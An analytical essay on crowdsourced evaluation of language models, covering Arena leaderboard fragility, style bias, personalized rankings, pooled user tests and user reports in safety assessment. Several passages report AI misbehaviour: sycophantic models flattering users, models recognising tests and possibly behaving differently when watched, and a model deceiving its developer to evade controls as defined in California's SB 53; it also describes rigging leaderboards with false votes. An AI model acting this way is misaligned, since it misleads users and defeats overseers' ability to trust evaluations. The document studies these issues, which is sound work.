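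| Data | Who decided | Results removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | The games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes changed which version of GPT-4 ranked first, but this is a worst case, because nobody would remove exactly those votes by chance. When a model has thousands of votes, two of them can move its score by only a fraction of a point, so the two versions must have been almost exactly level. The result shows that the lead that day was too small to matter, not that the scores were wrong. A model 100 points behind would have stayed behind. Basketball ratings are nearly as fragile, for the same reason. MT-bench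 rankings are much sturdier. MT-bench used 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, but it also compared only six models, which probably left wider gaps between them.

Arena now shows a rank spread beside each model's rank. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. If there are no such models, it may be the best. The spreads usually show that the leading models are tied, though Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on intervals could also change after a few votes were deleted.

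Deliberate manipulation is more worrying, because a cheat can choose which votes to add. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. Hiding the models' names doesn't fully prevent this, since other researchers found that an attacker could recognise models by their answers. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added a filter that removes votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Arena also removes conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's name, which make up less than 4% of votes. Its filter for prompts that many people repeat removes about 10%.

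### Style and context

Users often prefer longer answers with neat formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, tried to separate this preference from the quality of the content. It added the differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θA − θB + γz))

Here z stands for the differences in style and γ for their effect on voters. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so a gap of 20 words counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times the next largest. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

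These models are long out of date, but the problem remains. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI runs a similar ranking based on votes cast during ordinary chats. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a further adjustment for loading time, since users might favour whichever answer arrives first.

The adjustment may remove too much or too little. A longer answer is sometimes better because it shows its reasoning, and LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't separate these answers from padded ones. Users can also have good reasons to care about format, as when a student revising from an answer prefers headings. The adjusted ranking is more useful for judging what a model knows, and the unadjusted one for judging how much people like its default answers.

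The earlier part of a conversation also affects how people vote. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers 140,000 votes from the spring and summer of 2025, after the site began letting people continue a conversation with a new pair of models. About 70% of votes were the first in a session. Gemini models won less often after the first vote, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate fell much less when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model.

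In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserted into ordinary chats. It found that users favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena corrected for both biases by adding them to the formula, as LMSYS had done with length, but this method works only for biases that someone has thought to look for.

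### Behaviour instead of votes

A vote shows which answer looked better at the time. If the answer contains an invented reference or a subtle bug, the user may find out a week later or never. In June 2026, Arena opened Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks that involve tools. It bases the rankings partly on what users do, such as downloading a file, objecting or asking the model to try again.

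Scores based on real users' work can also reward the wrong behaviour, as two of Arena's did. Its "steerability" score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to score and one that made none got no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the calculation to judge every reply. Two weeks later, it fixed a similar fault in its score for command-line errors, which had covered only sessions where something went wrong.

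### Does the average hide differences in taste?

Even a perfect average could be a poor guide if people want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) investigated this with an early set of Arena votes from 13,383 people. For each of the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times, they ranked up to 20 models using only that person's votes and compared the result with the overall ranking.

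Gârbacea and colleagues compared individual people's rankings of models with the pooled ranking. They calculated the rankings with the Bradley–Terry model and with Elo, the chess rating system, which starts every model at 1,000 points and adjusts the ratings of the two models compared in each vote. The average rank correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model, because it has little to do with most people's preferences.

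Each person cast too few votes to support this conclusion. The 115 people submitted an average of 59 prompts, and each vote involves two of the 20 models, so each person judged a given model only about six times. A model with a 60% chance of winning each contest has a 46% chance of winning three or fewer out of six. One person's ranking would therefore look very different from the overall one even if everybody had the same taste.

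The size of this effect depends on how far apart the models' true scores are. Suppose everyone agrees on those scores and each model appears six times. If the scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, a rough calculation gives a correlation of about 0.55 between one person's ranking and the true one. If the standard deviation is 50 points, the correlation is about 0.3. The Elo result of 0.43 lies between these values, so it could occur even if everyone had the same taste.

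The Bradley–Terry result is harder to explain. Noise alone shouldn't reduce the correlation to almost nothing, and the same votes gave 0.43 with Elo. One possible cause is that Bradley–Terry works badly with so few votes. A model that wins its only two contests gets an infinite strength unless the software prevents it, and would rank above a model that wins five out of six. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley–Terry picks up individual preferences while Elo smooths them towards the average. That is less likely, because each person's Elo ratings started out equal and came only from that person's votes, so they contained no information about the overall ranking. An error in the calculation is also possible.

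The researchers did test for significance, but they compared the correlations with zero. They should have compared them with the correlation to expect if everyone had the same taste. A simulation can provide this:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes.
2. For each of the 115 people, keep the pairs of models they saw, but let the fitted probabilities decide each winner.
3. Rank the models for each simulated person with the same software, and calculate the average correlation with the overall ranking.
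4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

If the simulated people, who all share one taste, also average about 0.43 with Elo, the real result isn't evidence that tastes differ. If the simulated people average 0.7, the real voters disagree about something. Running the simulation with Bradley–Terry would show whether the method can recover a shared ranking from so few votes.

Another check is to split each person's votes into two random halves and rank the models from each. If people have stable preferences, their two rankings should agree more with each other than with a stranger's. The difference may be small, because each model appears only about three times in each half. If personal tastes varied as much as the models' shared quality, with a standard deviation of 100 points for each, a person's two halves would correlate at about 0.33, and one half would correlate with half of a stranger's votes at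 about 0.17. Without personal tastes, both correlations would be 0.2. An average over 115 people could detect a gap between 0.33 and 0.17, but one person's result would mean very little.

The split should keep whole conversations together, so that one long chat doesn't make someone look consistent. Each person could also be compared with strangers who asked similar questions. A programmer may look consistent because he always asks about code, in which case he needs a coding leaderboard rather than a personal one.

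Gârbacea and colleagues predicted people's ratings of models from the topics and style of each person's prompts. Their errors were 35% smaller for Elo and 12% smaller for Bradley–Terry than if they had predicted the average for everyone. Noise can't easily explain this result, because random votes shouldn't be predictable. But the test used only 18 people, and the researchers chose their prediction model's settings by how well it did on those same 18, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new people.

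None of this shows that people have the same taste. Itzhak and colleagues found that changing only the judge's standards can reverse a comparison, and Arena's voters almost certainly differ in their standards too. But the 115 voters are too few, and cast too few votes each, to show how large the differences are.

### Rankings for particular users

The simplest way to allow for different needs is to divide the votes by type of prompt. Since November 2025, Arena has had leaderboards for eight groups of occupations, such as law and government or medicine and healthcare, and one for the 5.5% of prompts that it considers expert-level. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee et al., 2026) also analyses Arena's data by type of prompt, as part of a proposal to let users set a ranking's priorities. Prompt-to-Leaderboard goes further and predicts a separate set of Bradley–Terry scores for each prompt.

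If a category has 1% of a leaderboard's votes, its margins of error are ten times as wide as those of the overall ranking. A lawyer may therefore have to choose between the overall ranking and a much less precise one for lawyers. The categories also group votes by what people asked, which doesn't show what they wanted from the answer.

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that ranks models on the topics and preferences each user chooses. The researchers sorted 10,794 Arena votes on creative and everyday prompts into 87 topics and took six prompts from each to make a test of 522 prompts. A user picks some topics and describes a preference, such as short answers. A small language model then judges each candidate's stored answers against those of a fixed opponent, and the user gets a ranking without reading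 hundreds of answers.

When Jia and colleagues switched from a preference for long answers to one for short answers, more than nine in ten pairs of models changed order. This shows that the judge follows instructions about length, but a program that counts words could do the same. They also report that the judge identified the preferred answer 97% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4o had read both answers and then written the stated preferences to favour one of them. Matching such a preference to its answer is easier than predicting what a real person will like. A better test would ask people to describe their preferences, have the judge rank the models for them, and then ask them to compare the top few blind.

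Taste does seem to play a large part in the original votes on such prompts. Two people checked 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. When both answers are acceptable, the vote reflects the voter's taste more than either model's ability.

Arena's *Product Changelog* records the July 2026 launch of AutoEvals, which also uses models trained on past votes to rank new ones. This is much faster than waiting for voters. But because the judging models learned from what people liked in the past, they could undervalue a new kind of answer that people would come to prefer.

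### Pooling tests

A vote is evidence that a program runs or that a contract keeps its legal meaning only if the voter checked. Users who write tests with clear grading criteria could pool those instead. Kaggle Community Benchmarks and Weval collect tests from their users, while Hugging Face's community evaluations and the Every Eval Ever project combine results in a common format. Carlini's published suite is an earlier, smaller example.

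Running everyone's tests on the same models would produce a large public benchmark made of real tasks. Combining the results people already have avoids new test runs but is harder, because they tested different models at different times with different software. If one person reports that Claude passes 80% of her tasks and another that GPT passes 60% of his, the two figures aren't comparable, because his tasks may be harder.

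The difference between two models on the same person's tasks is much easier to combine, for the same reason that Arena collects comparisons rather than marks out of ten. To use it, other people need to know:

- the exact version of each model, and the date
- the harness, effort setting and tools
- the result of every run of every task, not just a total
- how the user graded the answers, and whether they knew which model wrote them
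- how the user chose the tasks, and when
- which other models or prompts the user tried

The results for individual tasks matter because they show how often the models disagreed, which determines the margin of error. They also reveal duplicates, since 200 people who upload a result for the same Minecraft prompt have tested one task 200 times. The way the tasks were chosen can also decide the result. For example, ezyang's suite draws its tasks from certain models' failures, so pooling it with others would unfairly lower those models' scores unless he recorded how he chose them.

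Arena's public dataset is a good example of how to record votes. It includes the whole conversation, the result, the type of prompt, the amount of formatting, and each vote's place in its session. Researchers could study the effect of earlier answers only because Arena had recorded that order. The main fields listed for the dataset identify the session but not the person, which protects privacy but prevents anyone from checking whether a person's preferences stay the same from week to week.

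### A model for combining many small tests

The easiest way to pool the records is to add up all the passes and failures. This gives the most weight to whoever ran the most tasks and assumes that one model is equally superior for everybody. A hierarchical model avoids both problems by treating each user's true difference as one draw from a range of true differences:

dᵢ = δᵢ + error, with standard error sᵢ

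δᵢ is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ

Here dᵢ is the difference between models A and B that user i observed, and δᵢ is the difference they would find with unlimited tasks. The average of δᵢ over all users is μ, and τ measures how much δᵢ varies between users. The software estimates μ and τ from all users' results. If the results vary no more than chance would produce, the estimate of τ is near zero and one ranking is enough for everyone.

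Suppose 200 people each test A and B on 20 tasks of their own, and the estimates are μ = 2 points and τ = 8 points. A is slightly better on average, with a margin of error of about two points. But if the true differences between users follow a bell curve, B is better for about 40% of users. A leaderboard that showed only the average would rank the wrong model first for those users, though many of them would not notice the difference.

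The model also improves the estimate for each person. The developer from the section on small tests saw A pass 14 tasks and B pass 11, a difference of 15 points with a standard error of about 13. The best estimate for her is a weighted average of her own result and everyone else's:

estimate = w × dᵢ + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + sᵢ²)

Her own result gets a weight of 28%, so the estimated difference is about six points, and the chance that A is really better for her is about 80%. Based on other people's tests, a 15-point difference is probably an overestimate. If she had tested 115 tasks with the same result, her own result would get a weight of 69%.

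With more than two models, the same idea works in a version of Bradley–Terry that lets each model's strength for one person differ from its shared strength. This version could also settle the question that Gârbacea and colleagues raised. Researchers could fit it to all the votes together and estimate how much people's preferences vary, instead of calculating 115 unreliable rankings. They would still need enough votes from each person, but fewer than it would take to rank 20 models from that person's votes alone. They could also add a term for occupation, so that a new user who is a lawyer would start from other lawyers' results.

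Pooling can't correct errors that most users share. If people mainly upload striking results in favour of a model they like, μ will be wrong, and collecting more reports will only make the wrong value look more certain. The same happens if most of them use an LLM judge that prefers long answers. One remedy is to have users register a test before they run it, so that everyone can see which results are missing. Another is for a central organisation to run all submitted tests itself. This also keeps the harness constant, but the tests no longer measure the software people use.

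### Publishing tests without spoiling them

A test has to be public for other people to check it, but developers can then train on it. Arena partly avoids this problem because users keep writing new prompts, but it also gives developers the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models. The experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests how much such data could improve a model's results on similar prompts.

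Keeping tests secret also creates risks, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses those of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their methods. A private collection of tests from thousands of users could contain broken tasks like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, and outsiders would have no way to find them. They would also have to trust whoever held the collection not to show it to some developers.

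Private tests are also not completely secret, because running one through a developer's API sends the prompt to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models can collect every prompt that Arena sends them. The terms of service determine whether developers may train on a private user's prompts. The grading rules and correct answers can stay on the user's computer, so it makes sense to guard these most carefully.

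The organisers of a shared collection could publish each batch of tasks after a few months of use and replace it with new ones. Outsiders could then check old results, though the models would have changed by then. To prove that nobody had altered the tasks, the organisers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file at the start. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the contents, but an edited file would no longer match it. They could also publish some tasks immediately and keep similar ones back, as Willison does with his spare animals and vehicles. If a model suddenly did much better on the published tasks than on the hidden ones, the organisers would know to stop counting the published ones.

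## User evidence in safety assessment

Votes and shared tests mostly measure how well a model does ordinary work, but a safety assessment also has to cover faults that most users never meet. If a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice once in every 10,000 exchanges, someone who has 50 exchanges with it has about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰) of seeing such advice. Among 100,000 people who use it that much, it would happen about 500 times. By the rule of three, a single tester would need about 30,000 exchanges without such advice to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

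Evidence from many users helps even more when the harm falls on a small group. Suppose the bad advice goes only to the 1% of users who have an eating disorder, in one of every 100 of their exchanges. The average rate over all users is still 1 in 10,000 exchanges, but each person in this group has about a 40% chance of receiving the advice within 50 exchanges. A healthy tester could complete 30,000 exchanges without seeing it, unless she thought to write as a patient would.

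### Why a count of reports isn't a rate

Outsiders don't see the 500 cases. They see the reports that users file or post, and the number of reports depends on more than the rate of harm:

reports = exchanges × rate of harm × share of cases noticed × share of noticed cases reported

If users notice 40% of the 500 cases and report 5% of those, ten reports arrive. To calculate the rate from these reports, an analyst needs to know the number of exchanges, the share of cases users notice, and the share of those they report. The developer knows the number of exchanges, but outsiders usually don't. If there were 50 million instead of five million, the same ten reports would imply a rate of 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows the two shares. If a rival chatbot draws 40 reports, it may be four times as dangerous, have four times as many users, or just have a report button that is easier to find.

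Duplicates distort the count further, because one screenshot may reach a database many times as people pass it on. But an analyst who deletes every similar report can undercount, because 20 people who independently received the same bad answer are 20 cases.

Some harms produce few reports because users don't know to look for them. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the US using short scenarios, most about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of faults that show in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of faults that come from earlier decisions, such as how a developer collects and uses data. The survey didn't measure what people notice in their own chats, but someone who has never heard of a fault is unlikely to report it.

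Users enjoy some other harmful behavior, such as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In its two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, people rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Users' approval also helped the sycophantic GPT-4o update pass OpenAI's checks in 2025.

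Feedback on real conversations shows a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations flagged for a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when a user had actually acted on a distortion or adopted a distorted value judgement, but it stayed above average when a user had come to believe something false. This makes sense, because people can regret an action but don't know which of their beliefs are false. The ratings cover whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers.

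### The same advice for different people

A chatbot's answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?*, a paper by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues in the proceedings of the 2026 IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI, gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. The model's suggestion of a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but not for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

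To measure the difference, they wrote questions on health and money based on Reddit posts and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, either with no information about the user or with a profile. These are the scores, averaged over the three models:

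| What the judge knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| User with low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| User with medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| User with high vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable users, scores for the same answers fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). Scores rose for users with low vulnerability, so the judge wasn't simply marking answers down whenever it had a profile. But Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge against human experts, and the size of the drop may reflect o3's scoring as much as the advice itself. The profiles also came from people who had first described the dangers of bad advice for each client, so a judge reading about a highly vulnerable client could hardly miss those dangers. The direction of the effect is believable, but the two-point drop is a rough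 estimate.

Kempermann and colleagues also tested more realistic prompts, in which users mention one, three or five facts about their circumstances. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score from a judge who knew only what the prompt said about them. The researchers chose the facts from a list of 14, using either professionals' rankings of their importance for safe advice or regular chatbot users' rankings of how likely they would be to mention them. The two top-five lists had an average of 4.5 facts in common for health and 3.75 for finance. So the remaining gap isn't mainly due to users leaving out the most important facts, at least if they would disclose what they said they would. Five facts may be too few, or the models may not have used them well.

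The grader therefore needs to know more about the user than the prompt reveals. A personal evaluation has an advantage here because the tester knows her own circumstances. But a teenager recovering from anorexia might welcome the diet plan and give it top marks. In a better test for cases like hers, patients would supply the situations, and clinicians who know each patient's history would grade the answers.

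### What ordinary users have found

Users were finding harmful behaviour in software long before chatbots became popular. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects such cases. In one, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's automatic preview showed only him. Other users tried the cropping tool on more pictures and compared their results, including counterexamples. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before using it. In another, a team had spent months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

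The caption team had looked for the biases it expected, but users from other backgrounds noticed different ones. Shen and colleagues describe a typical audit as starting with one person's observation, which attracts attention, leads to theories and group testing, and sometimes ends in a fix. They picked cases that people had already noticed, so their paper can't show how often such suspicions turn out to be right.

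Later researchers have built tools to make this work more systematic. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 students look for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The students could view the results of two prompts side by side, study examples from expert audits and see what others had reported. They filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Deng and colleagues also cite a study in which people with disabilities found that image generators mainly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, looking sad and lonely.

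Ten professionals who evaluate AI systems reviewed the WeAudit reports, and all found something useful for understanding or reducing harm. But no expert team audited the same model, so the study can't show how many of the reported faults professionals would have missed.

The reports also show why counting them is a poor way to judge which harms are common. Of the tags for affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. No report combined income with age, or education with disability. The students may have found the most bias where they looked hardest, and the expert examples may have influenced where they looked. Deng and colleagues also recorded unsuccessful searches, and found that the students tried about five sets of prompts for every report. That ratio is useful for comparing audits, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see the same pictures, because the students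 were searching for harm.

Filtering users' reports by majority vote could remove the ones that a company's staff were least likely to have thought of themselves. Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers whether they could understand why each reporter saw a harm, and on average 80% could. In a few cases, every researcher understood the harm but most of the workers didn't. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reporters belonged to groups with few members among the workers. Several of the professionals preferred to look for surprise in other users' comments, partly because surprise predicts what will attract attention on social media. That helps a company protect its reputation, but a shocking picture may do less harm than unremarkable but bad medical advice.

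*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents suggest prompts, point out possible failures, draft the user's report and combine findings from many sessions for a company's staff. This could help people who don't know where to start or how to describe what they found. It could also make their findings less independent, since people who follow the same agent's suggestions may all test for the same problems.

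Chatbots that remember their users are harder to audit. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that some harms appear only as a system adapts to one person, and that people from the same demographic group can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is harmful. A tester with a new account might never see the behaviour that a long-term user reports. Cha also warns against having each user teach the system what hurts them, because members of minorities would then have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves.

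### Where users can send a report

A user who finds a dangerous fault first has to find out who wants to know about it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and found that even experienced AI researchers often didn't know which ones existed. Here are five of the 12:

| Channel | What it accepts | Systems covered | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
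| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Anthropic's | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | Google's | 8–9 | No |
| OpenAI's content reports | Safety incidents | OpenAI's | 6–9 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | Any | 13 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Any | 7 | Yes |

The forms differ in what information they collect and how they classify harms. Most record only the model's name, although developers told the researchers that they also need its version and how the person reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. There is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the same trick might work on several companies' models. Someone who wants to warn all of those companies has to fill in a separate form for each.

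FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to replace this repetition. Following a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, it accepts reports of all kinds of flaws, whether or not they have caused harm yet. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and the answers to the first questions determine which others the reporter sees. The form produces a machine-readable file that the reporter can keep or send to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. Some of these organisations have committed to receiving the reports. Longpre and colleagues revised the form after consulting 49 experts, but they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. A common format should at least make duplicates easier to recognise.

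Testers also need legal protection. Looking for a dangerous flaw can mean asking a model for something its rules forbid, which makes a careful tester look much like an attacker. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A form can't provide this protection, which Longpre and colleagues call essential. They acknowledge that difficult questions about researchers' liability remain.

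California has had an official channel since its law on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let both developers and members of the public report a "critical safety incident", and the office's portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts confidential reports from both. The definition is narrow. It covers:

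- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works)
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

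An ordinary user will rarely have evidence of any of these. Someone whose chatbot gave a diet plan to a recovering anorexic would have nothing to report under this law, even if many other people had received the same advice. The office also "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public.

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the public may not learn what happened to a report. An annual summary will cover incidents reported by the public and by large developers (CalMatters, 2025). The first is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it's unclear what consequences a report will have, and that the law doesn't protect outside evaluation firms from retaliation. The law does bar developers from punishing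 covered employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can learn from users without waiting for anyone to complain. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that works like this:

1. Take a sample of recent conversations with an existing model and remove identifying details.
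2. Delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement.
3. Check the new answers for known and unknown kinds of bad behaviour, and calculate how often each occurs.
4. After the release, compare these estimates with the rates in real use.

This avoids several of the problems with user reports. OpenAI knows how many conversations it sampled, and a case counts even if the user didn't notice it or liked the answer. The company studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or about 7, though the worst errors were around tenfold. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5,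 the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54%, close to chance, for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. With only 20 behaviours, both percentages rest on few cases.

Another reason to use real conversations is that models have become better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass an artificial one and may then misbehave with the public. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations such as SWE-bench. It may behave differently in those evaluations, though these results don't prove that it does.

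OpenAI has since assessed GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 real coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI lists models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results. OpenAI also tests models on difficult requests drawn from real use, which can show how a model handles hard cases but not how often they arise.

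Even a perfect simulation would not solve the problem that Kempermann and colleagues found. The grader sees the conversation but not the user, and removing identifying details to protect privacy may remove some of the facts that make an answer dangerous.

Studying users' conversations reduces their privacy, though OpenAI takes steps to limit this. It used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow it to improve its models with their data, removed account details automatically and published only totals. But details such as a rare illness in a small town can still identify a person. The sample also leaves out people who refuse permission, and they may be the ones who discuss the most sensitive problems.

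Privacy also keeps outsiders from checking the results, because OpenAI can't simply hand over the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tried WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose contributors got free access to chatbots and agreed to publication. Sheahan and Carroll had recent models answer about 100,000 of these conversations again and compared the resulting estimates with the company's private data. For three recent models, the estimates were within about a factor of three on average. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11.

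That is precise enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but often not enough to tell which of two similar models is safer. The old chats are also mostly short, and errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to tool-using agents. A newer public collection would help, but its contributors would have to agree to publish long working sessions that may contain their employers' files.

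### Weapons knowledge and rare disasters

Some dangers are unsuitable for testing by the public. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Unless she is a specialist, she can't tell a working method from a convincing mistake, or whether the answer adds anything to what is already in libraries. The second question matters under California's law, which doesn't count information that is publicly available in a similar form. If the method works, she has dangerous instructions, and posting them as evidence would spread them. Having thousands of users try the same thing would multiply this risk without making any of them better at judging the answers.

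Specialists can run such tests under controlled conditions. Ordinary users can still help by privately reporting that a model has started to answer a request it should have refused, without asking it to continue. Even keeping sexual images of children as evidence may be a crime, so FLARE-AI includes a question about them at the start and directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

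A sample of real conversations can also miss rare disasters. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Developers therefore still need red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke the worst behaviour. Testers can create a dangerous situation a thousand times in a day instead of waiting for it to arise.

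An absence of complaints is weak evidence that these failures don't happen. The 100,000 users from the start of this section have five million exchanges between them. A failure that occurs once in ten million exchanges has about a 40% chance of happening at least once among them. If users notice and report 2% of cases, the chance that anybody reports it is about 1%, so there will almost certainly be no complaints whether or not the danger exists. An absence of complaints is much stronger evidence against a common fault that people recognise. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 exchanges and users report 2% of cases, there should be about ten reports, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 10,000. If users enjoy a harm, they might not complain even when it occurs once in 100 exchanges.

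### A formal role or a source of leads

Supporters of a formal role for user evidence want developers or regulators to be required to collect reports, review them and consider them when deciding whether a model is safe enough to remain on sale. The best argument for this is that some faults come to light only in use. Twitter and the caption team had both tested for bias, and Anthropic's own evaluations missed declines in Claude that its customers had noticed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) makes the same point from inside a developer and describes how reasoning models can find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. A regulator that ignores users depends mainly on tests that the developer designed, and if the authorities are free to leave reports unread, nobody has to answer them.

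The argument for treating user evidence only as leads to investigate is that it has statistical faults. A regulator that ranked models by complaints would penalize popular ones, and a rival or a political campaign could file complaints in bulk. Developers would have a reason to hide the report button. Attention would also go to harms that are visible and easy to describe, while flattering answers went unreported and weapons risks went unnoticed. Users, including those a fault had already hurt, would do much of the work unpaid.

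These objections are strong against using the number of reports to measure danger, but much weaker against requiring developers to investigate. Suppose 40 people report that a chatbot has set calorie targets for users recovering from an eating disorder. The developer could rerun the reported prompts to confirm the fault, then search a random sample of 300,000 conversations and have clinicians check every suspicious answer. If they confirmed 30 cases, the rate would be about 1 in 10,000, with a plausible range from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 7,000, not counting any cases the search missed. Finding none would suggest a rate below 1 in 100,000, provided the search could recognise such cases. A law could require developers to investigate in this way and publish the result. The estimated rate would be much the same whether 40 or 400 people had complained.
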